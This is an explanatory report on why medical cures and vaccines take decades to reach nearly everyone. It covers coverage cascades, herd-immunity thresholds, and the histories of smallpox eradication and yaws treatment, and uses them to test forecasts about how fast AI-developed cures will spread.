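# Why a cure takes so long to reach nearly everyone, and what that means for forecasts about AI

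## Saying exactly what is being estimated: cure, coverage and eradication

The diffusion of a medical treatment is its spread from the people who developed it to the people who need it. Historians, economists and health agencies study it through vaccination records, drug sales and counts of disease. A treatment that works can exist for decades while millions of people go without it. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963. It is cheap, and two doses protect almost everyone who gets them, yet about 16 percent of the world's children missed even the first dose in 2025, according to figures in UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated.

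The question of how long a new cure will take to reach everyone is really several questions, and their answers can be decades apart. A cure is a treatment that ends an infection or illness, whereas a vaccine prevents one. This affects delivery, because every newborn is a new person to vaccinate, while a health service with a cure has to find people who are already sick, some of whom do not know it.

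### How a good drug can help few people

Efficacy is the share of people for whom a treatment or vaccine works when given properly. Researchers measure it in trials, where staff check the diagnosis, supply the drug and make sure patients take it. Coverage is the share of people needing a treatment or vaccine who have received it. Coverage affects the number of people who get better as much as efficacy does, though news reports about a drug usually lead with efficacy.

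Take an invented illness with 1,000 sufferers in a poor rural district, and a drug with 95 percent efficacy.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | | 1,000 |
| Go to a clinic | 50 percent | 500 |
| Find the test and the drug in stock | 80 percent | 400 |
| Get the right diagnosis and the drug | 75 percent | 300 |
| Finish the course | two in three | 200 |
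| Recover because the drug works | 95 percent | 190 |

No single step here fails badly, yet coverage is 30 percent and the drug cures 19 percent of the sick. Raising the drug's efficacy to 100 percent would cure ten more people, while getting every sick person to a clinic, with nothing else changed, would cure 190 more.

The steps loosely follow a "coverage cascade" recommended by an expert group that the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF convened, as described in *A rapid systematic review and evidence synthesis of effective coverage measures*. The last step, called effective coverage, is the share of people in need who get the expected benefit. T. Tanahashi of the WHO had already proposed measuring health services stage by stage in 1978, but according to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, his paper was hardly cited for the next thirty years.

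In *Access to artemisinin combination therapy for malaria in remote areas of Cambodia*, researchers multiplied a malaria patient's chance of getting an effective drug by the chance of taking it as directed. The product was 9 percent in ordinary districts, 19 percent where outreach teams visited, and 40 percent where trained villagers tested and treated their neighbours. These numbers are rough because the adherence rates came from 44 patients on one regimen and 37 on the other. Still, the gap between districts came from how the drugs were delivered, not from the drugs themselves.

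Some people who get the drug are still not cured. *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* notes that the most common first-line malaria drug in sub-Saharan Africa can clear nearly 100 percent of infections when patients take it properly. *Global estimation of anti-malarial drug effectiveness* estimates that drugs of that family cured about 72 percent of patients worldwide under routine care in 2016–2019. It lists drug resistance, poor-quality drugs, weak health systems and unfinished courses among the causes of lower cure rates. Epidemiologists call the cure rate under routine care effectiveness, to distinguish it from efficacy, which is measured in trials.

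### Control, elimination and eradication

Coverage measures the share of people reached, but health agencies often set goals for the disease itself. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* summarises the standard vocabulary, which comes from a March 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and working to keep it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means stopping transmission in one country or region, with continued effort to keep the disease out. Eradication means permanently ending all cases worldwide, so that the effort can stop. Extinction means the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory, which nobody has achieved for any disease.

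Official documents use "elimination" more loosely than the 1997 definitions do. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed documents from the WHO and its partners and found nine kinds of goal covering 27 infections. Six of the nine amounted to control under the 1997 definitions, although several had "elimination" in their names. Leprosy officially reached "elimination as a public health problem" in 2000, which for leprosy meant less than one case per 10,000 people. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* explains that the WHO's plan to eliminate cervical cancer aims for fewer than 4 cases per 100,000 women. The virus that causes the cancer could still circulate after every country had met that target.

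The slippage happens partly because governments find it easier to pay for elimination than for control. But *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* uses the example of leprosy to warn that when governments relax after declaring "elimination", progress stalls at best and the disease rebounds at worst.

True elimination can be reversed too. In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's office for the Americas, withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. The same lineage of the virus had circulated in each country for at least twelve months, which is the test for renewed local transmission, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles in 2016, later lost that status, regained it in 2024 and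 lost it again in 2025 after an outbreak in Canada. A forecast that a disease will be "gone" from a country by some year therefore doesn't cover whether it will return.

### The coverage that stops an infection

An infection that passes between people can be stopped without reaching everyone. The basic reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R is 5, one case leads to 5 and those lead to 25. If a share p of the population is immune, and these people are spread evenly through it, each case infects only R × (1 − p) people on average. When that number is below 1, cases dwindle until transmission stops. This happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

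Vaccines are imperfect, so coverage has to be higher than that. If a vaccine with efficacy E reaches a share V of the population, the immune share is V × E, and the coverage needed is

V = (1 − 1/R) / E

*Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) gives the critical vaccination level as (1 − 1/R) / E, where R is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and E is the vaccine's efficacy. For R = 5 and a perfect vaccine, the level is 80 percent. For R = 15, roughly the textbook figure for measles, and a vaccine with 97 percent efficacy, it is 0.933 / 0.97, or about 96 percent. A vaccination programme can therefore miss one person in five and still stop the less contagious infection, but only about one in 26 for measles.

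When efficacy is below 1 − 1/R, the formula gives a required coverage above 100 percent, so vaccinating the whole population would not end transmission. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) uses a central starting assumption that one dose of measles vaccine at nine months of age is 77.5 percent effective. At R = 15, that implies a coverage of 120 percent. The paper caps the effectiveness of two doses at 98 percent, which lowers the required coverage to about 95 percent. That matches the target in PAHO (2025) of 95 percent of people with two doses in every community. Worldwide, second-dose coverage was 77 percent in 2025, and 57 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks that year. In the United States, where coverage among kindergarten children had fallen to 92.4 percent, more than 5,400 people caught measles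 in 2026, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

R is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The customary range for measles is 12 to 18. When Fu and colleagues estimated R from 172 antibody surveys in 57 low- and middle-income countries, the results ran from 0.93 to 147. Only 13 percent fell inside the customary range, and three quarters fell below it. Part of the variation reflects real differences in how people live and mix, and part comes from the survey method, since surveys that covered only children gave a median of 13.2 and surveys that also covered adults gave 5.2. An R of 15 is best treated as a rule of thumb, on the cautious side for many places.

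The formula also assumes that people mix at random and that vaccination is random among them. Neither is true, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the coverage needed. Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group in which each case infects one. Vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group alone could prevent outbreaks, and if that group were a fifth of the population, that would be only 16 percent of everyone. Clusters of unvaccinated people raise the coverage needed. A country at 97 percent coverage can contain a religious community at 60 percent, and if R is 15 and the members mostly meet one another, a single case there will infect about six people. Fine and colleagues advise programme managers to distrust target thresholds and aim for 100 percent, knowing they will fall short. They also point out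 that the incentive to get vaccinated weakens as coverage nears the threshold, because the disease becomes rare while the risk of side effects from the vaccine stays the same.

Once coverage passes the threshold, how fast an epidemic ends depends on how far coverage exceeds it. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013), in *Towards the endgame and beyond*, note that elimination takes twice as long when each case infects 0.75 others as when it infects 0.5, other things being equal. With R = 5 and a perfect vaccine, those figures correspond to 85 and 90 percent coverage, so the extra five points halve the time to elimination.

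The formula does not apply directly to a cure for an infection, because it assumes lasting immunity and many cured people can catch the infection again. Wide use of a cure still lowers transmission, since someone whose infection ends early has less time to pass it on. This is part of the reason for mass drug administration, which means giving a drug to a whole community without testing each person first.

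### Illnesses that do not spread

A vaccine protects unvaccinated people only by blocking transmission, so one that prevented symptoms but left infectiousness unchanged would protect its recipients and nobody else. Vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* bacteria prevent both illness and carriage of the bacteria in the nose, and in some populations one- to two-thirds of the total fall in disease came among people too old to have had the vaccine.

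High blood pressure, diabetes and most cancers do not pass from person to person, so R has no meaning for them and there is no coverage threshold. If 800 people in 1,000 get a perfect vaccine against an infection with R = 5, the other 200 are safe as well, for as long as coverage holds. But a perfect cure given to 800 of 1,000 people with a non-infectious illness leaves the other 200 ill. At 96 percent coverage 40 stay ill, and at 99 percent, 10. Tetanus has no threshold either, although it is an infection, because people catch it from bacteria in soil and not from each other.

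Because there is no threshold, partial coverage is never wasted. An untreated neighbour does not make a cured patient ill again, even if coverage is only 40 percent. With measles, if a programme stalls below the threshold, unprotected children can accumulate for years and a very large outbreak can follow. The losses on the way to treatment look much the same for both kinds of illness. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* describes a scheme that sorts people with high blood pressure into five groups: never screened, screened but not diagnosed, diagnosed but not treated, treated but not controlled, and controlled, which is the only group that gets the full benefit.

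### When to start counting, and when to stop

A forecaster can count the years a treatment takes to spread from the discovery behind it, from the first usable product, or from the launch of a campaign to deliver it. According to *The story of measles in five charts* by Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, scientists isolated the measles virus in 1954, the vaccine followed in 1963, and the WHO launched its Expanded Programme on Immunization, with measles among its first targets, in 1974. By 2000, 71 percent of children were getting a first dose, according to Gavi's *Measles vaccines have contributed to dramatic reduction in cases and deaths*. Reaching half the world's children therefore took at most 46 years from the isolation of the virus, 37 from the vaccine, or 26 from the campaign. Counting from the campaign makes the spread look quickest because it leaves out the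 years before anyone had committed to pay for it. Counting from discovery includes laboratory time as well as delivery time. The first usable product is the fairest start date for a question about delivery alone.

The choice of end point changes the answer even more. Suppose coverage follows a smooth S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end, and takes ten years to climb from 10 percent to 50 percent. It then takes another ten years to reach 90 percent and eleven more to reach 99 percent. Measured from 10 percent, the time to reach half is about a third of the time to reach 99 percent, for the same product in the same countries.

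Real programmes have done worse than the curve. First-dose measles coverage peaked at 86 percent before the Covid-19 pandemic and has never reached 90, more than sixty years after the vaccine arrived. Second-dose coverage was 17 percent in 2000, so full protection reached half the world's children decades later than a single injection did. The first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis did reach 90 percent of infants in 2025, but UNICEF describes global coverage as stuck in the same narrow range since 2009. About 13.5 million children born during that plateau are zero-dose children, who have not had even the first dose of the basic routine vaccines. They are part of the last fraction, the people still without a treatment when most others have it, and a curve fitted to the first 80 percent is little help in predicting when vaccines will reach them.

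Zero cases is a different threshold from high coverage, and it is sometimes reached first. An infection with R = 5 can disappear from a country once a little over 80 percent of people are vaccinated, well before coverage reaches 99 percent. For a non-infectious illness, zero cases would require a cure that works in every patient and reaches all of them, including the people who fall ill next year. The useful threshold there is 90 or 99 percent of patients treated, with the number still untreated stated beside it.

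Some forecasters, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expect cures made with AI to spread through the poorest countries within years rather than decades. Others predict more broadly that everyone will share in the gains from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

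## First comparison case: smallpox, the one human disease eradicated

Smallpox was a viral disease that began with a fever and then covered the body in pus-filled blisters. In Asia it killed about a third of the people who caught it, and it scarred or blinded many survivors. Doctors had no cure, and health workers eradicated the disease with a vaccine, so smallpox is an imperfect model for the spread of a cure. It is still the natural first comparison because it is the only human disease that has been eradicated.

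### From Jenner to the last case

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took material from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into the arm of a boy named James Phipps. Cowpox is a mild infection related to smallpox. The boy stayed healthy when Jenner later exposed him to smallpox. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Jenner that future nations would know smallpox only from history (Foege 2011, *House on Fire*), but the disease lasted another 171 years.

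Much of the delay came about because heat quickly ruined the vaccine. At first doctors kept it going by passing it from one person's arm to another's. A Spanish expedition of 1803 took it to the Americas by vaccinating 22 orphan boys in turn during the voyage (Crawford, 2019). Industrialised countries had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s, but in hot climates vaccinations often failed. A heat-stable vaccine developed in the 1920s was difficult to produce. In 1955 Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute found a way to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it lasted several months at 37°C.

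*Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) is the WHO's official history of the campaign, written partly by people who had run it, including its leader, Donald Henderson. According to the closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, a Soviet delegate proposed global eradication in 1958 to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body. The Assembly agreed unanimously in 1959 but voted no special money. At the time, 60 percent of the world's people lived where smallpox was constantly present. For the next seven years, the WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on smallpox.

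In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved US$2.4 million a year for smallpox eradication, by a very narrow margin. The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began on 1 January 1967 and aimed to eradicate the disease within ten years. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Independent commissions checked each formerly infected country at least two years after its last known case, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

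| Counting from | Year | Years to the last natural case, 1977 | Years to the declaration, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner's vaccine | 1796 | 181 | 184 |
| Collier's freeze-dried vaccine | 1955 | 22 | 25 |
| The Assembly's decision | 1959 | 18 | 21 |
| The intensified programme | 1967 | 10 | 13 |

The date of the first usable smallpox vaccine depends on the place. Jenner's was usable in England in 1796, but a villager in India or Nigeria had little chance of getting a reliable one before the late 1950s. For the poorest countries, 22 years is therefore a fairer count than 181.

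The ten-year figure (nearly eleven) covers only the last stage. By 1967 smallpox had already disappeared from the rich countries and some poor ones. It remained in 31 countries and territories with a combined population of more than a billion, where it caused 10 to 15 million cases a year.

### A vaccine and a needle that suited the work

The intensified programme began by improving the vaccine supply. Before 1967, many vaccines fell below international standards when they left the factory. The WHO set up laboratories to test them and found that some batches donated by industrialised countries also failed. India had been using a liquid vaccine that spoiled in the heat, made in 14 state laboratories. The national government had no power to close them, so officials had to persuade each state to stop production, and the last one did so in 1970. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union gave India about 650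 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine.

The other new tool was the bifurcated needle, a short metal pin with two prongs. Indian vaccinators had been using the rotary lancet, a toothed instrument twisted into the skin. According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, the official history's chapter on the country, each vaccinator needed a helper, a bag of equipment and a supply of boiling water, and seldom vaccinated more than 25 people a day. The wounds often became infected, and some villagers paid vaccinators to leave them alone.

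In 1969 India's National Institute of Communicable Diseases compared the needle with the lancet by using one on each arm of children who had been vaccinated before. With the strongest vaccine, the needle produced a satisfactory response in 56 percent of 84 children and the lancet in 26 percent. With the weakest, the figures were 32 and 12 percent. In practice, a vial of vaccine served 40 to 50 people with the needle, compared with about 15 with the lancet. Even so, the large northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar did not adopt the needle until 1971, and vaccinators who were used to working slowly mostly continued to do so.

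### Why high coverage was not enough in India

India had launched its own eradication campaign in 1962. Teams aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population, after which officials expected transmission to die out. By 1966 the teams had reported 440 million vaccinations, in a country of about 500 million people. In 1967 India reported 84,902 cases, the most since 1958.

Part of the explanation is that the reported coverage was false. In the winter of 1962–63, Delhi had 346 cases in an area where the number of vaccinations equalled more than 80 percent of the population. Surveyors found that only 63 percent of people there had been vaccinated, and that the vaccination had worked in 86 percent of them, so only about 54 percent of the population was protected. In five other districts that claimed 80 percent coverage or more, actual protection ranged from 54 to 73 percent. Vaccinators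 had filled their quotas with the people who were easiest to find, so some schoolchildren were revaccinated every six months while younger children and the poorest families were missed. Some records showed successful revaccinations of people who had been dead for a year.

Smallpox also sometimes kept spreading where coverage really was high. In 1970, a team visiting the western Indian state of Gujarat found high immunity everywhere it went, but it also found an epidemic. Most of the cases were among the 5 to 10 percent of people who were unvaccinated, and many were in slums or among migrant labourers. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that a 1969 survey of Central Java, an Indonesian province of 23 million people, found more than 95 percent vaccinated. Yet the province recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the 5 percent whom the campaign had missed. That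 5 percent amounted to more than a million people, who often lived near one another.

Travelers then carried the virus between such groups. India's railways ran 10,800 trains a day in 1972–73, according to a Harvard teaching case (2025), and people who fell ill away from home often made long journeys back to their villages.

### Searching for cases and surrounding them

From 1967 the WHO judged each national programme by how many smallpox cases remained, with zero as the goal. Earlier campaigns had counted vaccinations. The change exposed how little officials knew about where the disease was. Inspectors who toured four Indian states in 1967 estimated that reports covered no more than a tenth of the cases. Punjab recorded 1,370 cases that year but reported only 273 to the national government. Many supervisors took an outbreak as proof that local staff had vaccinated badly and deserved punishment,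 which gave the staff a reason not to report cases.

The programme's most important method, surveillance and containment, was to search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one. Foege first used it as the main strategy in eastern Nigeria in 1966, when he was a medical missionary and had too little vaccine for everyone. His team mapped the outbreak and vaccinated people only in the affected villages and their surroundings. Six months after the first case, eastern Nigeria was reporting no new ones, according to Rosenberg, Laney and Tingvall (2022), in *Vision Zero in Disease Eradication*. Foege compares the method to firefighters aiming their water at the house that is burning. WHO planners had always intended to use containment once mass vaccination had made smallpox rare, but the Nigerian work suggested that it could come first.

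The method suited the way smallpox spread. Patients became infectious only when the rash was visible, so searchers could find nearly everyone who was passing on the virus. People fell ill about two weeks after infection, and vaccination in the first days after exposure could still prevent the disease or make it milder.

In India the new approach began in earnest in the autumn of 1973. Each round had several steps:

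1. More than 100,000 health workers set out to cover the country's villages in seven to ten days, with monthly rounds in the worst areas. A worker took one village or city district a day, showed people a picture of a smallpox patient, and asked about cases in the past two months at schools, markets, tea-shops and the homes of the poorest families. In later rounds, as Henderson and Klepac (2013) recount in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, the workers went from house to house.
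2. Supervisors revisited some villages to check the work, choosing the remotest ones.
3. A doctor confirmed each suspected case, and a team isolated the patient, traced the source of the infection and vaccinated the people nearby. The programme sometimes paid beggars with smallpox to stay in isolation.
4. Managers measured the results. From 1974 the WHO's targets were to discover 75 percent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case, to start containment within 48 hours of discovery, and to have no new cases more than 17 days after that. A later case usually meant that the team had missed somebody.

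The first search of Uttar Pradesh found 5,989 cases in a week, compared with 354 reported the week before. This overstates the gap, because the searchers also counted cases from the previous two months. The search also showed that the disease was concentrated in a small share of places, which needed vaccinators at once. In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar together, workers found new outbreaks in about 2,100 of some 180,000 towns and villages, or a little over 1 percent, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*.

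India recorded 88,114 cases in 1973, 188,003 in 1974 and 1,436 in 1975. Cases rose in 1974 partly because better searching found more of them and partly because of a real epidemic in Bihar, which had two thirds of the cases. The rise looked like failure at the time, and in July 1974 the health minister, Karan Singh, had to answer in the Parliament of India (1974) for an epidemic said to have killed over 36,000 people. The last Indian outbreak ended ten months later, in May 1975, about 19 months after the first big searches.

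Widespread vaccination also contributed. In the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, smallpox stopped spreading less than six months after a single containment team started work in 1968, but the state's smallpox officer credited an unusually good vaccination campaign. Surveys from 1969 onwards found vaccination scars on 92 to 99 percent of Indians aged five and over. The containment teams were therefore working in a mostly immune population, and the same method would have been harder to use in a population with no immunity. In parts of eastern and southern Africa, good vaccine and the new needle sharply reduced smallpox even where programmes were weak.

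### What made smallpox easier than most diseases

*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* and the official history give similar lists of the features that helped eradication. *Lessons and Benefits* calls the combination unique among human infections. A typical new cure would have only some of these advantages.

| Advantage | Smallpox | A typical new cure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cases | Villagers could recognise the rash, and people without symptoms did not spread the virus | Often missing, because many illnesses cause no symptoms for years or need a laboratory test |
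| No animal host | The virus lived only in people | Common among infections, but it helps with eradication more than with reaching patients |
| Lasting protection from one dose | One vaccination usually protected for ten years or more | Rare, since many cures take weeks and leave the patient able to catch the infection again |
| Heat-stable product | Freeze-dried vaccine could go a month without refrigeration | Usual for tablets, unusual for protein drugs and gene therapies |
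| Backing from rival powers | The Soviet Union gave vaccine, and the United States was the largest donor | Unlikely, unless the disease frightens rich countries too |

How much people feared smallpox strongly affected how hard governments worked to eradicate it. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of smallpox was mild and killed few people, and governments there gave it low priority between 1959 and 1966. A cure for an illness that disables people without killing them may also get low priority, however well it works.

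Rich countries also had a selfish reason to help. They were still vaccinating their own populations against a disease they no longer had, in case a traveller brought it back. This cost the United States about US$150 million in 1968, counting vaccinations, lost work and checks on international traffic. The whole global campaign cost about US$298 million from 1967 to 1979, of which the affected countries paid about two thirds. By one estimate, every 26 days the United States now saves as much as it contributed to the campaign. Few new cures would offer a donor comparable savings, because treating diabetes in Malawi does not remove the need to treat it in the United States.

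### Could it have failed?

*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter by people who ran the smallpox campaign, describes success as "by no means a certainty" even in the final months, and says that luck and politics often decided the outcome in individual countries. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the disease back after the war of independence. In January 1974 the WHO had only enough money for two or three more months of searching in India. The programme survived because China had declined US$900,000 that the WHO had set aside for it, and the director-general agreed to send that money to India. In August 1976 health workers in Ethiopia contained what should have been the world's last outbreak, but war and fleeing refugees carried the virus into Somalia. The chapter concludes that the success of any harder or less well supported campaign would be very doubtful.

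David Sencer, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control during the campaign, drew a more hopeful lesson in his foreword to Foege's book. He thought India had shown that a government could apply ordinary good management, with supervision, evaluation and accountability, from its remotest villages to its largest cities. Rosenberg and colleagues, who interviewed Foege and other veterans of eradication campaigns, also think the best results depend on the best management.

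India's record gives this view some support. The 1962 campaign employed more than 13,000 people and failed, while the 1973 campaign succeeded in less than two years. The official history also blames much of the earlier trouble on a shortage of capable leaders, and notes that governments would readily hire thousands of vaccinators but balked at adding a few senior supervisors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by 1973 India also had better vaccine, better needles and more foreign money.

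Management also remained poor in many places, but the vaccine's durability made up for it. In 1975, the year India got rid of smallpox, 85 percent of the refrigerators in Uttar Pradesh's district health offices did not work. Much of the vaccine was still good because it could withstand three or four months of heat. A cure that needed refrigeration would have spoiled there.

Good management has worked less well against measles, which spreads more easily and is infectious before the rash appears, so containment teams arrive too late. The United States had plenty of money and experienced staff when it set out to stop measles transmission by 1982, but it did not succeed until 2000.

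## Campaigns that stopped short: yaws and malaria

Unlike smallpox, yaws has a cure but no vaccine. It is a bacterial infection of the skin and bones that passes between children through skin contact, mostly in poor, hot and humid places. It does not kill, but it permanently disables about one in ten untreated people. According to Science (2018), scientists discovered in 1948 that a single injection of penicillin cured it, and sores usually healed within weeks. Yaws is therefore the closest historical match to a cheap, one-dose cure for a disease of poor people, and children still catch it 78 years after that discovery.

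### Twelve years of penicillin

The WHO and UNICEF began a mass treatment campaign against yaws in 1952. *Eradication of Yaws* (Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin, 2014) reports that by 1964 teams in 46 countries had examined about 300 million people and treated more than 50 million patients and contacts. It also reports that estimated cases, including those of two rarer related infections, fell by 95 percent, from some 50 million to 2.5 million.

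These numbers are rough. *The return of yaws* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2008) reports that the campaign treated, not just examined, 300 million people in 50 countries. The WHO estimated that 160 million people were infected in 1950, three times the usual starting figure. The historian Nancy Leys Stepan, quoted in Rinaldi's *Yaws Eradication* (2012), attributes such disagreements to poor reporting in many of the countries.

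The fall in yaws was large and fast. In villages around Nsukka in eastern Nigeria, where teams treated more than 90 percent of residents, yaws dropped steeply within a year. The quick recoveries persuaded neighbours to come forward. A forecaster in 1964 would probably have expected yaws to disappear before smallpox.

### Why it came back

Yaws can stay in the body for years without symptoms and then flare up again. Doctors call this latent infection. For every patient with visible sores there may be five or six latent carriers. At a conference in Enugu, Nigeria, in 1955, experts concluded that success depended on treating everyone infected, carriers included, and that coverage below 90 percent was inadequate. The treatment rules drawn up at the same time were looser:

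| Share of a village with visible yaws | Whom the teams were to treat |
|---|---|
| More than 10 percent | Everyone |
| 5 to 10 percent | Patients, all children under 15 and close contacts |
| Less than 5 percent | Patients, their households and other close contacts |

In a village of 1,000 people where 4 percent had sores, a team would treat the 40 patients and the people close to them. The village might also have 200 or more carriers, some of them among those contacts, but the team had no easy way to identify the rest. The Enugu conference favoured treating whole communities even where yaws was less common, but most countries treated only patients and their contacts. Indonesia, which relied on selective treatment and repeated surveys, took two to three years to bring yaws down to the level that Nigeria reached in one.

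The rules for stopping were lenient too. From 1960, a programme could end mass treatment once its last survey covered at least 80 percent of the population and found active yaws in no more than 2 percent and infectious yaws in no more than 0.5 percent. A village of 1,000 could pass with 20 visible cases, perhaps 100 carriers, and 200 people nobody had examined.

Governments then disbanded the specialist teams that had searched for patients and left the remaining 5 percent of cases to ordinary health services. Clinics waited for patients to come in, and the people who still had yaws lived farthest from any clinic. Kingsley Asiedu, who later ran the WHO's yaws work, was a doctor in a remote district of Ghana in the 1990s. He told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that his staff treated the patients who came but did not search the villages for more, because their goal was control.

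Yaws also became a lower priority. A disease that disfigures children but does not kill them gets little attention once it becomes rare. By the late 1970s yaws was resurging in West Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The World Health Assembly called for renewed efforts in 1978, and Ghana started a joint yaws and yellow fever project with foreign money in 1981, but after 1985 attention shifted to HIV and other emergencies. Several countries stopped reporting cases after 1990. "The disease was not eliminated, but the programme got eliminated," Asiedu said of this period. When the WHO set up a department for neglected tropical diseases in 2006, its first list left yaws out.

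Latent infection and the early handover are hard to separate as causes of the disease's return. Carriers made the return possible, and with the search teams gone, nobody caught the new cases early. A programme that searched well might have coped with carriers by treating each flare-up before it spread.

India did something like this. It used penicillin, the drug of the 1950s, and added a target date, a national task force, outside evaluations and cash rewards for reporting cases that were later confirmed. It reported its last case in 2003, and the WHO certified it free of yaws in 2016, so far the only country with that status according to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*. That is strong evidence that the old drug was good enough, at least for a government able to fund its own search for cases.

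### A pill and a new deadline

In 2012 Oriol Mitjà, a Spanish doctor working on the Papua New Guinean island of Lihir, published a trial of azithromycin, an oral antibiotic, in 250 children with yaws. Within six months, one dose cured 96 percent of the children who took it, and a penicillin injection cured 93 percent of the rest. Because the pill requires no needles or nurses, volunteers can give it to a whole population, including carriers.

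The same year, the WHO adopted a new plan called the Morges Strategy, after the Swiss town where the experts met. Teams would aim to treat everyone in an affected community once, reaching more than 90 percent, and then return every six months to treat patients and their contacts. The target was eradication by 2020. Asiedu and colleagues estimated that this might cost as little as US$100 million, not counting drugs or staff already employed by governments.

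Early results were good, but some infections remained. On Lihir, teams treated 83 percent of the population in April 2013, and active cases fell from 323 to 33 in twelve months. In the Solomon Islands, a 2014 mass treatment against trachoma, an eye infection, used the same drug at a lower dose. *Impact of Community Mass Treatment with Azithromycin for Trachoma Elimination* reports that none of the 897 children examined six months later had active yaws. But blood tests found current infections that skin examinations had missed, in 2.8 percent of those who had taken the drug and 6.5 percent of those who had not.

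### One round of treatment against three

John, Beiras and colleagues (2022), in *A Trial of Three Rounds of Mass Drug Administration with Azithromycin*, tested whether repeating the mass treatment would reach more of the carriers. They worked in New Ireland, a province of Papua New Guinea, from April 2018 to October 2019. They took 38 wards, each a group of three to five villages with 56,676 people between them, and assigned 19 at random to each of two plans:

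- **The standard plan:** one mass treatment, then two rounds, at six and twelve months, in which teams treated only people with yaws-like sores and their contacts.
- **The intensive plan:** three mass treatments, at the start, at six months and at twelve months.

Anyone aged 15 or over took four 500 mg tablets in front of a health worker, and younger children took fewer. In each five-day round, teams spent three days at a central point in the village and two going from house to house to reach people who had not come.

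| | Standard plan | Intensive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doses given | 24,848 | 59,852 |
| Active yaws at the start | 0.46 percent | 0.43 percent |
| Active yaws at 18 months | 0.16 percent (47 people) | 0.04 percent (10 people) |
| Latent yaws at 18 months, in a sample of children | 6.5 percent | 3.3 percent |

After 18 months, active yaws was about four times as common under the standard plan as under the intensive one, and latent yaws was twice as common. The uncertainty range for the first ratio is wide, from under two to about seven, because so few cases were left. The intensive plan still clearly did better, and random assignment makes another explanation unlikely.

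The intensive plan did not eliminate yaws either. The doses work out to about 76 percent of residents per round, well short of 90 percent. John and colleagues suggest that teams missed carriers or active cases, or that people from neighbouring wards brought the infection back. Covid-19 stopped travel, so they could not check whether the gains lasted more than six months after the final round. The plan also took about 500 extra doses for each active case prevented.

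Drug resistance had also appeared. Three of the ten remaining cases in the intensive wards carried a mutation that protects the bacterium from azithromycin, and researchers had already found resistance in five patients in one village on Lihir. Three cases are very few, but if resistant strains survive mass treatment while the others die out, the drug will fail in a growing share of the last cases.

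A newer study from the same country, *Integrated mass drug administration for yaws eradication* (Xu, Yohogu and colleagues, 2026), followed an ordinary government campaign in the province of West New Britain. Health workers offered azithromycin and three drugs against parasitic worms to all 320,000 residents, mainly in December 2023. Only 55 percent took the azithromycin, but clinic visits for yaws fell by 41 percent compared with New Ireland, which had no mass treatment in that period, and they stayed down for at least six months.

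Nurses diagnosed most of those cases by eye, and visits for other skin diseases also fell by 30 percent, so some of the drop may have come from the other drugs clearing up sores that weren't yaws. Six months is also too short to see carriers relapse in large numbers.

Xu and colleagues combined six earlier studies in a network meta-analysis, which links trials that share a comparison to compare treatments that no single trial has tested against each other. Relative to no treatment, one round of azithromycin cut the odds of active yaws by 85 percent and three rounds cut them by 96 percent. The plausible ranges overlap, from 55 to 95 percent for one round and from 76 to more than 99 percent for three. The figure for three rounds depends on the 2022 trial, so it is more a restatement of that trial's result than separate evidence for it.

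### How much yaws is left

In 2024 ten countries reported 152,164 suspected cases of yaws to the WHO, of which laboratories confirmed 996. The WHO counts yaws as endemic, or constantly present, in 16 countries, and lists 82 more countries and territories as formerly endemic with their current status unknown. *Absence of human yaws and detection of Haemophilus ducreyi in skin ulcers* (2026) gives totals of 87,877 suspected cases in 2020 and 123,866 in 2021.

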